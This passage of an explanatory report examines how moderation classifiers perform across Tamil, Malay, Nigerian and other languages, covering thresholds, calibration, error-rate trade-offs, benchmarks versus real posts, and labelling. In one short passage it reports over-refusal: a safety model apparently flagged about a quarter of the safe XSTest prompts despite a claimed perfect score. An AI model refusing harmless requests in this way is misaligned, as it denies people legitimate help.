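The real gaps are probably larger, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English test questions, and such translations are easier for other models. On one reading test, the 25 models got 83.5% right when a person had translated the questions into Tamil and 92.6% when a language model had. None of the questions mixed languages on purpose.

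Low confidence also causes delay, because many companies let a classifier act alone only when its confidence passes a threshold and send everything else to a person. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested this rule on three commercial services with a threshold of 0.9. They used 1,000 voice-assistant requests, such as asking for the time, in each of 51 languages. Even when a service understood a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Microsoft's service handled 75% of the English requests automatically and 33% of the Tamil ones.

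The English requests were the originals and the others were translations, which might have favoured English. So the researchers also used requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. The pass rate for the English versions was still 25 to 33 points higher.

ECE can fail to show this gap. For OpenAI's service, it differed from the English figure by at most 1.8 points in any language, while the share of requests handled automatically was up to 32 points lower than in English. A model that is right 70% of the time in Javanese and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it never reaches a threshold of 0.9. Sorting voice commands is much simpler than judging a caption about a temple, but a platform that automatically clears posts above a fixed confidence would have the same problem. Harmless stories in some languages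 would wait for a reviewer while the English versions were cleared automatically.

### The paired Tamil–English experiment

The paired study mentioned earlier, *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, ran the same content through one system in English, a Tamil–English mixture, and Tamil.

The researchers started from the texts in *HateBench* (2025), which are about 34 identity groups. Language models wrote the texts, people labelled 11,016 of them by hand, and *HateBench* kept the 7,838 with a usable label. The researchers then used a public code-mixing tool to produce the mixed versions, which contain romanised Tamil, English words and irregular spelling. Each version kept the label of its English original. The researchers read 500 random pairs to check that the meaning and the label had survived. In all, they discarded about 1,000 candidates, roughly a quarter of those generated,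 which left 3,017 test texts in each of the three forms.

The researchers took multilingual BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on the English texts only. It scores each text for hate. The system allows texts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above a higher one and sends the rest to review. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds on 738 other English texts and chose 0.031 and 0.80, the pair that sent the fewest texts to review while letting through at most 5% of the hateful ones and flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. They kept the same thresholds for the mixed and Tamil texts, as a company might if it tuned a system in English and then used it everywhere.

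| | English | Tamil–English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| All texts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Texts treated differently from the English version | – | about 27% | about 56% |

Mixing languages made the system stricter. It allowed fewer hateful texts, but it also flagged 50% more harmless ones and doubled the reviewers' work. After mixing, the system sent 34% of the harmless texts it had passed in English to review and flagged 1.5% of them. It also flagged 28% of the harmless texts it had sent to review in English. These shares imply that about four in five of the newly flagged harmless texts were already borderline in English, and that mixing pushed them over the upper threshold.

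Some of these sentences were not borderline. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", where only *oru*, Tamil for "a", is not English. Another sentence objects to the idea that there is anything bad about being a Muslim. The system sent the English version to review and flagged the mixed-language version. Political reporters write sentences like these.

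Much of the extra review results from the lower threshold, because the system allows a text only if it scores below 0.031. Harmless English texts usually did, but most texts in Tamil, which the classifier had not seen in its hate-speech training, scored between the two thresholds and went to review. At a minute per text, reviewing the texts held back from 10,000 posts would take about 23 hours in English, 50 in the mixture and 106 in Tamil. The low rate of missed hate in Tamil is therefore mostly due to the reviewers, and a platform with few people who read Tamil could not count on it. The researchers also tried no upper threshold below 0.80, and a lower one might have shortened the queue in all three forms.

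The exact figures would not carry over to a real platform. A language model wrote the original texts, and software mixed the languages. "Racial group indigenous" is odd word order in English, and a real Tamil speaker mixing languages would probably write something smoother, so clumsy wording may account for some of the changes. Discarding a quarter of the texts may also have removed the messiest ones, though messy texts are common in real posts. Hate is far more frequent in the collection than on any platform, and none of the texts are news reports with quotations, a publisher's name or a photo.

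The result also depends heavily on the classifier. The researchers tried two others without further training. MetaHateBERT flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts in English and 43.6% in the Tamil–English mixture, and it treated 61% of the texts differently in the two forms. HateBERT sent every text to review in both forms, so its decisions were consistent but useless. A current large language model would probably perform far better on Tamil–English text than any of the three. The experiment still shows that a system can meet its error limits in English and exceed them on the same content in a mixture, even when its settings stay the same.

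### Repairing the scores, and what it costs

The simplest repair is a separate threshold for each language. Somebody labels a sample of posts in, say, Tamil, and the platform picks the threshold that gives the error rate it wants. Du and colleagues found that this takes few labels. With a target of 95% accuracy, thresholds fitted on 50 labelled items per language gave 93.7% on average, 200 items gave 94.7%, and 500 gave 94.9%.

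At 95% accuracy, the models could handle about 85% of answers alone in English, 79% in Malay, 72% in Chinese, 71% in Hindi and 60% in Tamil. The rest would need a person or a better model.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found the same trade-off on real news. Vangala and Vangala trained one small classifier to sort articles in 16 African languages by topic, aiming to be wrong on at most 10% of articles. A threshold fitted on all the languages together met the target on average, but only 79.5% of the automatic labels on Somali news were right. A separate Somali threshold raised this to 94.4%, but also raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%. For Nigerian Pidgin, that share stayed under 8%.

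They also found that the labelled sample has to resemble the posts the system will see. When they fitted thresholds on one official part of a tweet dataset and tested them on another, the correct label for Nigerian Pidgin passed the threshold 84.8% of the time instead of the intended 90%. When they shuffled the two parts together and split them at random, it passed 90% of the time. A platform that calibrates on last year's election posts may therefore find its thresholds inaccurate in the next campaign.

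Moderation needs more careful sampling than classifying news topics does, because violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 500 posts contains half a violation on average, which is far too little to set a threshold. The platform has to label posts that score near or above the threshold, and do so for every rule. It also has to do this for each mixture of languages. Malaysia's four main languages can combine in 11 ways, which makes 15 groups when each language on its own is included. At 500 labels per group, one rule needs 7,500 labels, and more if Tamil script and romanised Tamil are treated separately.

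Per-language thresholds also require detecting each post's language, and language detectors do badly on mixed text. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, and a standard detector labelled 44% of these texts as English. The model they tested gave Hindi higher scores than English, so the English threshold was looser. They had set the thresholds to accept half of all answers, but 75% of the mixed ones got through. People could evade a filter in the same way. A platform could avoid the detector by fitting thresholds to countries or groups of accounts, for example by treating all Malaysian posts as one group with their natural share of mixing, but each threshold would still average over very different posts.

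Recalibration corrects the scores and keeps the threshold the same. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output by a constant, T, before it is converted to a probability. Engineers fit T on labelled examples, and a T above 1 pulls all the scores towards 0.5. Du and colleagues fitted a separate T for each language on 500 items, and the average expected calibration error across the 13 languages fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. When they used the English T for the other languages, the models became underconfident by 2.1 points.

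For a classifier with a single score, temperature scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold. With T = 2, a score of 0.94 becomes 0.80, so removing posts above 0.80 after scaling is the same as removing posts above 0.94 before. Temperature scaling cannot correct the scores for language B in the earlier example, because it can bring 0.80 closer to 0.50 but never to it. Language B needs a method that can also shift scores up or down. Liu and colleagues tested one, contextual calibration, which estimates the model's built-in lean towards one verdict and subtracts it. It worked well on users' messages and needed no labelled examples, so it could suit languages that have few, though their tests did not include any such languages.

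Moving a threshold or rescaling the scores does not change the order in which the model ranks posts. If harmful and harmless Tamil posts are mixed together in the ranking, every threshold will produce many errors, and only a better model or better input can fix the ranking. Du and colleagues measured how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. It was 89.5% in English and 85.3% in Tamil.

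Translation is one way to improve the input. When Yao and colleagues used a language model to translate all the requests into English, the gap between English and the other languages at a threshold of 0.9 shrank from 8.6–11.7 points to about 1 point. When they gave each language its own threshold with the same error target, English still led by 7 to 14 points, compared with 17 to 19 points before translation. But these requests were short commands, which are easy to translate, and they had originally been written in English. When Haber and colleagues translated Singaporean Reddit comments, they missed about a quarter of the attacks they could otherwise have caught. Translation can therefore make scores comparable while removing some of what they are supposed to detect.

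The remaining option is to send doubtful posts to people. The paired study tried two ways of choosing them. The first sends a text to review if the classifier's confidence in its verdict is below 96.5%. The second runs the system on two versions of the text, in this study the English and the mixed one, and sends it to review if the outcomes differ.

| Tamil–English texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts allowed | Sent to review |
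|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 10.4% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Review unless 96.5% confident | 3.2% | 1.6% | 41.7% |
| Review if the two versions disagree | 4.6% | 0.3% | 35.5% |

Comparing two versions seems better than the confidence rule because it misses fewer hateful texts and leaves a shorter queue. But the researchers already had the perfect English original. A platform would have to translate the mixed post itself and pay for a second pass, and a bad translation can cause a false disagreement or hide a real one. The researchers did not test any of this. With either method, people who mix languages wait longer for their posts to clear, which for a news portal may be as bad as a removal.

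Small samples are a risk for all these repairs. Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to a 5% error target, but on new requests the error exceeded 5% about half the time. This is expected, because a threshold aimed at exactly 5% will land above it as often as below. A stricter procedure that keeps the error under 5% with 90% confidence needs more labels. With 300 labels per language, it found a usable threshold in 63% of trials on Microsoft's service and 55% on Perplexity's, but only 11% on OpenAI's. When it finds none, a person has to review every request.

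### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Even a platform that did all this perfectly and wanted to treat every language the same would have to choose which error measures to equalize. Precision, the false-positive rate and the miss rate cannot all match when violations are more common in one language than in another.

This follows from the earlier formula for precision. Solved for the false-positive rate (FPR), with PPV for precision, p for prevalence and FNR for the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, it becomes:

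FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to resolve a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were right because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. When those rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal precision for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

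The same applies to two languages on one platform. In this example, both have a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| Per 10,000 posts | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct removals | 800 | 160 |
| Wrong removals | 200 | 40 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% | 0.4% |

A harmless post in the first language is more than five times as likely to be removed as one in the second. If the platform instead set the false-positive rate at 2.2% for both languages and kept the miss rate at 20%, precision in the second language would drop to 42%, and most removals there would be mistakes.

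A better classifier narrows the gap but does not close it. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05, the false-positive rates would be about 0.56% and 0.10%. Far fewer people would be affected, but the ratio would be the same as before because it depends only on the two prevalences. Even well-calibrated scores can give unequal precision at a threshold, as Chouldechova points out. If the posts above 0.8 mostly score 0.99 in one language and 0.81 in another, about 99% of the removals will be right in the first and 81% in the second, even though every score is accurate.

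The false-positive rate matters most to a newsroom because it is the chance that the platform takes down a lawful story. Platforms mostly publish precision instead, which is the share of removed posts that actually broke the rules. A company could truthfully report the same precision in Malay, Tamil and English while removing harmless posts several times as often in the language with the highest rate of real violations.

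## Accuracy on real posts in India and Nigeria

Test sets, like the samples that platforms use to fit thresholds, should resemble what people publish, but most public ones do not. Because hate speech is rare, researchers collect examples by searching for slurs, insults and the names of minorities instead of picking posts at random. The resulting test sets contain a much higher share of hate than ordinary posts do, so a model can score well on them and badly on ordinary posts. This difference can be measured in India and Nigeria because researchers have also labelled large random samples of tweets from both countries.

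### Why scores drop when hate is rare

The usual measure in these studies is average precision. Researchers rank the posts by the model's score, highest first. At each hateful post they calculate precision, the share of posts up to that point that are hateful, and then average these values. If a sample has three hateful posts and the model ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) ÷ 3 = 60%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of hateful posts in the sample.

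Average precision therefore falls as hate becomes rarer, just as precision did for the illustrative classifier that screened a million posts. Of that classifier's flags, 97% would be right on a benchmark where 30% of the posts are hateful, but only 11% would be right on traffic where 0.16% are hateful.

This arithmetic applies to every classifier, but it explains only part of the drop. Ordinary posts also contain topics, targets and dialects that the benchmark lacks, and a model can be less accurate on those.

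### Nigerian tweets

For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users who gave a Nigerian location. About 77% were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, and 1% each in Hausa, Yoruba and a mixture of English and Pidgin. Four Nigerian annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Insults that did not attack somebody's identity counted as offensive, not hateful. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 90% of them.

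The team trained the models on 4,012 tweets found with keywords or with a model that flagged likely hate. Between a quarter and a third were hateful. The team then tested the models on tweets held back from this collection, on 1,965 tweets that the models had scored highest (half of them hateful), and on 29,999 random tweets, of which only 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

| Average precision | Held-back tweets | Top-scored tweets | Random tweets |
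|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T (built on Nigerian tweets), with Nigerian labels | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| BERTweet (built on English tweets), with Nigerian labels | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Google's Perspective API | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, no extra training | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| XLM-T, with American labels | – | 51.8% | 0.6% |

The best models are still about 200 times better than chance on the random tweets. But no threshold gave them both precision and recall above 50%, so a platform that used them to remove posts automatically would either remove mostly posts that weren't hateful or miss most of the hate.

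Local labels made the largest difference. The model with American labels gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting that means "How are you?", because one of its words is spelled like an English slur for Jews. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model would be better at Hausa.

The 34% is also effectively a result for English tweets. If hate were equally common in every language, three or four of the 49 hateful tweets would be in Pidgin and perhaps one in Hausa or Yoruba. That would explain why BERTweet, which was trained on English tweets, did as well as the model built for Nigeria.

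The main source for the other languages is *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a set of labelled tweets in 15 African languages. The team searched for tweets using keywords from native speakers and from the followers of social media influencers, but most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot were harmless. This was partly because the same word can be neutral in one region and abusive in another. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria and can be an insult in the south. For Hausa, Igbo and Pidgin, the team therefore had native speakers pick out likely hate and abuse before others labelled it. Three to six people worked on each of the four Nigerian languages. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 for Pidgin to 0.80 for Igbo, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

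| | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled | 6,644 | 5,003 | 4,879 | 10,599 |
| Hateful | 5% | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| Abusive | 35% | 70% | 54% | 49% |
| F1 for hate, model trained on all 15 languages | 73 | 91 | 12 | 49 |
| F1 for hate, GPT-4o with 20 examples | 41 | 75 | 53 | 57 |

The Yoruba collection has only 150 hateful tweets, too few for the trained model to learn from, and GPT-4o did far better on Yoruba. In Hausa, the trained model did much better than GPT-4o. A platform that picked one of the two for all of Nigeria would therefore do badly in at least one of the country's main languages.

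All these scores come from collections in which 40% to 75% of the tweets are hateful or abusive, compared with under 2% in the random Nigerian sample, so precision on real posts would be much lower. Muhammad and colleagues tell users of their data not to use it to build automated removal systems and to keep native or near-native speakers in the process.

### One day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test across countries. They started with all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022 and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages (including Indonesian) and four countries (including India and Nigeria). Three annotators labelled every tweet in a sample, and all three agreed 93.4% of the time. The team then compared average precision on existing research datasets with that on the day's tweets.

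| Sample | Hateful tweets that day | Model | Research datasets | The day's tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | Perspective API | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| India | 1.7% | Model for abuse in mixed Tamil | 47.1% | 6.2% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | NaijaXLM-T | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | Perspective API | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | Perspective API | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | Open Indonesian model | 90.2% | 3.5% |

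NaijaXLM-T scored 30.9%, close to its 33.7% on the earlier random sample, so the Nigerian result holds up on different tweets. The Indonesian model has the best benchmark score in the table but the worst score on real traffic, so anyone choosing a model by its published results would have picked the one that did worst in practice.

Hate was equally rare in the Nigerian and Indonesian samples, so rarity can't explain the difference between them. Tonneau and colleagues found that the targets of the hate explained it better. Across the 12 samples, models did better where the research datasets covered the groups that people attacked that day (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples made no significant difference. In India, 41% of the hate was about religion, mostly against Muslims, and Indian datasets concentrate on religion and caste. Hate over politics was common in the Indonesian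 sample and in most of the others, but research datasets tend to give it little coverage, and it was over-represented among the hate that the models missed in 10 of the 12 samples.

Much of what the models wrongly flagged was ordinary swearing. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Many of the harmless tweets with high scores only mentioned hate, such as one in which a user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". A reporter covering that remark would write nearly the same sentence.

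The figures have several weaknesses. When only 0.3% of tweets are hateful, a sample contains only about 60 of them. The Nigerian model had an advantage because the annotators partly used its makers' definition of hate. The Indian sample isn't broken down by language, and because English dominates Indian Twitter, it is a harsh test for a model trained on code-mixed Tamil. Platforms also have better tools than the public models, and can use a user's history and the rest of the conversation.

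Newer models have not removed the problem. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, extended the collection to 540,000 tweets and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on it. The model caught most of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging a great many harmless ones. A platform could probably do better today, because stronger models now exist and GPT-5.1 was given no examples or extra training. The researchers also checked which tweets were still online five months later. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, hardly more than the share of harmless ones, and a tweet's language made no detectable difference.

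### How much human review would make up for it

Software that can't be trusted to remove posts can still rank them for people to read. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. According to *NaijaHate*, reviewers who read the 1% ranked most likely to be hateful would find 60% of the hateful ones. That is 9,200 tweets a day, or about 150 hours of work at a minute each. At a prevalence of 0.16%, around 880 of the 9,200 would be hateful, or about one in ten.

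Reviewers would have to read 10% of all tweets to find 76% of the hateful ones, which would take about 1,530 hours a day. Going from 1% to 10% would add 83,000 tweets, of which about 235, or one in 350, would be hateful. A small team can review the first 1%, but few companies would pay to review the rest.

Nigeria is one of the better cases. In most of the *HateDay* samples, reviewers would find only 20% to 40% of the hate by reading the top 1%, and 70% to 90% by reading the top 10%. The 2026 study also accounted for how many people interact with a tweet, and let reviewers start with the hateful tweets that were spreading fastest. Preventing 80% of the exposure to hate in all eight languages would then cost about 7.9% of the company's global revenue. Tonneau and colleagues consider this an upper bound, because they assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use.

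Another way to reduce errors is to act only on repeated evidence. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes a field experiment in Nigeria in which researchers used NaijaXLM-T to find people who spread ethnic hate. A user qualified only after posting, reposting or liking at least two tweets with a hate score above 0.9. When the team checked 50 of these users by hand, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. That is much better than one in ten, but the method was still wrong for about one user in five. Requiring two tweets also wouldn't protect a newsroom, because a reporter who covers a trial every day repeats the same quotations and would soon reach that threshold.

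### Indian languages and mixtures

*IndicGuard* covers ten Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. Its developers at L3Cube Labs in Pune fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to label messages to chatbots, and the chatbots' replies, as safe or unsafe. On users' messages, its F1 scores ranged from 0.872 in Tamil to 0.891 in English, so it seems to work almost equally well across languages. It did worst on culturally sensitive material such as caste and religion, averaging 0.852, compared with 0.923 on attempts to trick a chatbot.

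The small gap between languages is weak evidence of performance on real posts. The developers made both the training data and the test questions by running existing English and Hindi safety data through Google Translate. Models tend to do better on machine translations than on text by native speakers, as Du and colleagues found with their Tamil questions.

The developers also report that the model never refused a harmless request on XSTest, an English suite that includes both unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They mention no translation, so the result almost certainly applies only to English.

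It is also probably wrong. The developers give an accuracy of 100% on safe prompts, 58.57% on unsafe prompts and 58.67% overall. If w is the share of safe prompts, then:

100w + 58.57 × (1 − w) = 58.67

This makes w about 0.2%. XSTest as published has 450 prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. The reported percentages exactly match a run in which the evaluation counted one prompt as safe and 449 as unsafe, and the model flagged 263 of the 449. In that case, the 0% would rest on a single prompt, and the model must have flagged at least 63 of the 250 safe prompts, or about a quarter, because only 200 prompts are unsafe.

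Even a correct result on XSTest would not transfer to news, because its prompts are questions to a chatbot rather than headlines or captions, and none of them quotes a politician. The developers warn that safety systems can suppress legitimate political discussion and satire, especially in mixed-language text, but they did not test for this.

Few tests include text that mixes languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The best-known Hindi–English hate collection dates from 2018 and, as is usual, overrepresents hate. *Neither Here Nor There* reports that 1,656 of the collection's 4,567 tweets are hateful, or 36%, about 21 times the share in a day of Indian tweets.

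Smaller tests show the same weakness on quoted and reported speech that functional tests found in Singapore's languages. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) discusses one in which the best model without extra training correctly classified 54% of 100 Hinglish YouTube comments, when guessing would be right about half the time on a balanced set. The model had trouble with statements containing words such as "rape" and "sex". Indian newspapers regularly cover rape trials, so this kind of error would affect them badly. The sample is tiny, and the model dates from 2024 or earlier.

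Researchers can generate mixed-language text in bulk with software, but it tends to be tidier than what people write. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), which presents a benchmark mixing English with four romanised Indian languages, acknowledges that its text may contain too little of the inconsistent spelling and mixing within words found in real use. Tamil speakers, for example, write *super-a-irukku* ("it's great"), which attaches a Tamil ending to an English word.

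### What Tamil speakers report

Test scores don't show what platforms do with real accounts. For *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, Bhatia and Elswah (2025) surveyed 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka and interviewed 17 people, including moderators, creators and platform staff. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group in Washington, has compared their study with three studies of other languages with little training data: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Quechua.

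Staff at the large American platforms described a system that barely takes language into account. Reviewers sometimes see a Tamil post only in machine translation into English, with no indication of the original language. Platforms that employ Tamil speakers often assign them random posts from around the world. One policy lead said this keeps the rules consistent, but it also means that a Tamil post may never reach a reviewer who could have understood it.

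Users complained about both kinds of error. About 63% of the 110 who had reported harmful content said the platform left it up. A journalist said that platforms ignored death threats in Tamil when she reported them, but removed the screenshots she posted to document the abuse. If her account is right, the platforms mistook quoting abuse for committing it.

About 57% of the respondents, or 83 people, said they had had content removed, and most said it was political. Of these, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, 11 gave political reasons, and 12 accepted that they had broken a rule. Only one blamed the platform's poor understanding of their language. These answers are opinions from a sample too small to represent Tamil speakers. Users rarely learn why a post was removed, so someone whose post was removed because of a bad translation could easily suspect censorship.

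### Political news that platforms took down

In the clearest case involving a news organisation, *Tamil Guardian* lost its Facebook and Instagram accounts after reporting on the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam. The Tigers fought for a separate Tamil state until Sri Lanka's army defeated them in 2009, and several governments and platforms list them as terrorists. Interviewees told Bhatia and Elswah about other removals: newspaper clippings from the 1980s; photos of shops called Prabhakaran, a common name that the Tigers' leader also had; and a picture of friends holding gloriosa lilies, a flower Tamil nationalists use as a symbol.

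None of these removals can be firmly attributed to software. It is reasonable to suspect software that matches names or images, because a person reading carefully would be unlikely to remove a photo of a shop sign. But Bhatia and Elswah also found that the big companies had been slow to build automated tools for Tamil. A rushed reviewer with a list of banned symbols, or one with only a bad translation, could make the same mistakes. The Sri Lankan government also asks for removals, and the users never found out whether it had done so in their case.

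The evidence from India is thinner. A 2021 Tech Policy Press article, *social media platforms are silencing social movements*, mentions suspended accounts linked to India's farmers' protests and the removal of basic news stories about Tamils in Sri Lanka. It describes some removals around the world as apparent accidents that platforms soon reversed, and attributes others to organised mass reporting. A quick reversal could follow either an automated or a human error.

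The best-known removal in Nigeria was of a tweet by the president that contained provocative remarks about Biafran separatists. Twitter deleted it in 2021, and the government blocked the service from that June until January 2022. The tweet was not a news report, and accounts of its removal do not suggest that software made the decision. Muhammad and colleagues write that platforms in the Global South have censored posts by spotting keywords out of context, but they don't give a Nigerian news story as an example. Given the results of the Nigerian tests, wrongful removals of news are likely wherever a platform lets a classifier act alone, but no such removal has been documented in Nigeria.

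### What carries over to South-East Asia

The effect of rarity applies to Malaysia and Singapore as much as to Nigeria. Indonesian is the closest language to Malay in these studies, and its result is a reason for caution about Malay. A Malaysian platform or regulator that sees a 90% score on a Malay benchmark should expect a far lower score on real posts until someone has tested the model on a random sample.

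The Nigerian success with local labels carries over less well to Malaysia. It depended on a platform where three-quarters of the posts were in English, so a model already trained on English tweets only had to learn the local usage. Malaysians write much more in Malay, and Chinese and Tamil add two more scripts, whereas the four Nigerian languages in *AfriHate* all use the Latin alphabet. India is the better comparison because its posts use several scripts and romanised text.

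Indian data could be of limited help with Malaysian and Singaporean Tamil. Experts told Bhatia and Elswah that Tamil datasets lean towards the way Indians speak and write. Indian collections also concentrate on hate about caste and against Hindus and Muslims, while a Malaysian one would need to cover Malays, Chinese, Indians, migrants and the parties that claim to represent them. In *HateDay*, covering the right targets mattered more than the number of examples, so a modest Malaysian collection that does this may be more useful than a large imported one.

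A large number of speakers does not guarantee good tools either. *IndicSafe* (2026) describes 12 South Asian languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion native speakers, as short of data compared with English. When a Tamil fact-checker asked a Californian company to support the language, the company replied that Tamil speakers were under 2% of the world's population. Companies have even less commercial reason to build tools for Malaysian Tamil, which is a far smaller market.

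Human review is cheaper in countries with smaller populations. In 2022 Indonesian users wrote roughly 5 million original tweets a day, so reading the top 10% at a minute each would take nearly 9,000 hours daily, about six times as much as in Nigeria. Malaysia and Singapore would need fewer hours, but reviewers would have to cover at least four languages and their mixtures. Companies do not always disclose basic numbers, and the 2026 study had no figure for Indonesian when it compared moderators by language.

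## Who labels the examples, and what local annotators change

The Nigerian classifiers improved most when Nigerians labelled their training data. Every moderation classifier learns what counts as a violation from examples labelled as breaking a rule or not. The people who write the rule and label the examples therefore largely decide what the system will remove.

Platforms publish little about how they label examples, but GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published a good deal. It has released two versions of a classifier called LionGuard and a test set called RabakBench (*rabak* is local slang for "extreme"). GovTech built them to screen chatbot prompts and replies, but a platform has to go through the same steps.

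### From a written rule to a model's standard

Labeling starts with a written rule, and a few words in it can determine thousands of labels. Two GovTech papers classified hatred based on sexual orientation differently. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2025) counted it as hateful. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces RabakBench, counted it as an insult because the paper does not treat sexuality as a protected trait in Singapore.

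The rules are also broad. LionGuard's definition of violent text covers anything that depicts death, violence or injury, and RabakBench's includes text "describing" physical harm, so a plain court report about a stabbing fits both. LionGuard's instructions also require a text to be marked toxic if there is a 50% chance that it is. That may suit a government chatbot, where wrongly blocking a message does little harm, but on a platform it would increase over-removal.

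Annotators then apply the rule, and they disagree. Suppose three people label the sarcastic comment from earlier, "Bagus lah, bakar lagi" ("Great, go on, burn some more"), and one takes it as real encouragement. Developers usually need a single label. A majority vote marks the comment as harmless, just as if all three had agreed, while a consensus rule discards it. Developers can instead record that a third of the annotators saw a violation. Training adjusts the model's scores to match the recorded labels as closely as possible, so unrecorded disagreement has no effect on the model.

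Foo and Khoo had three language models label 138,000 forum comments and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. On 200 difficult texts that the team had labelled itself, these consensus labels had an F1 of 0.983, compared with 0.916 for majority labels. But the 0.983 covers only the 61% of texts on which the models agreed. In the full collection, the models agreed on whether a comment was safe about 72% of the time, and the team trained the safe-or-unsafe classifier only on those comments. The excluded comments probably include much of the irony and politics.

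### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, two annotators label two batches of 20 posts.

| | Batch with many violations | Batch with few violations |
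|---|---|---|
| Both say violation | 8 | 1 |
| Both say harmless | 8 | 15 |
| Only annotator A says violation | 2 | 2 |
| Only annotator B says violation | 2 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the batch with few violations, each annotator marks 3 posts out of 20, or 15%. By chance alone, both would say "violation" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and "harmless" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, a total of 74.5%. They agree just as often in both batches, but in this one most of the agreement is about posts that nobody would question.

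The same effect explains why the *HateDay* annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Tonneau and colleagues say in their 2026 study that even people agree only moderately at the boundary between hate and non-hate, but nearly all tweets are far from that boundary.

Foo and Khoo also hired 95 people in Singapore through an annotation company to label 11,997 of their comments, with three people per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 52.9% of the time, which implies about 69% agreement between any two. If the workers marked half the comments as unsafe, kappa would be about 0.37, which is weak. If they marked a fifth, it would be about 0.02, no better than guessing. Foo and Khoo don't report the share, so the true kappa is unknown. Unanimity was much higher for self-harm (95.5%) than for hate (70.6%) or toxicity (67.3%), partly because self-harm is rare.

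### What a local reader adds

Local readers understand words that a dictionary would define incorrectly. When Foo and Khoo tried Meta's Llama 2 as a fourth labeller, it mistook *po chai* pills, a Chinese stomach remedy, for a possible sexual enhancement drug. It also classed *ya loh* ("yeah") as mild profanity. It marked nearly every text as unsafe, and Foo and Khoo dropped it.

"Ceca" is the most useful example for news. CECA, the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, is a trade pact between Singapore and India, and Singaporeans who resent Indian workers turned its initials into a slur for Indians. LionGuard caught a comment about "CECA dogs" that OpenAI's and Google's moderation services and Meta's LlamaGuard all missed. But a business story about the pact uses the same initials, and the glossaries that GovTech gave its labelling models define the word only as a term for people.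 The rest of the instructions don't mention the pact either, though the models may still recognize it.

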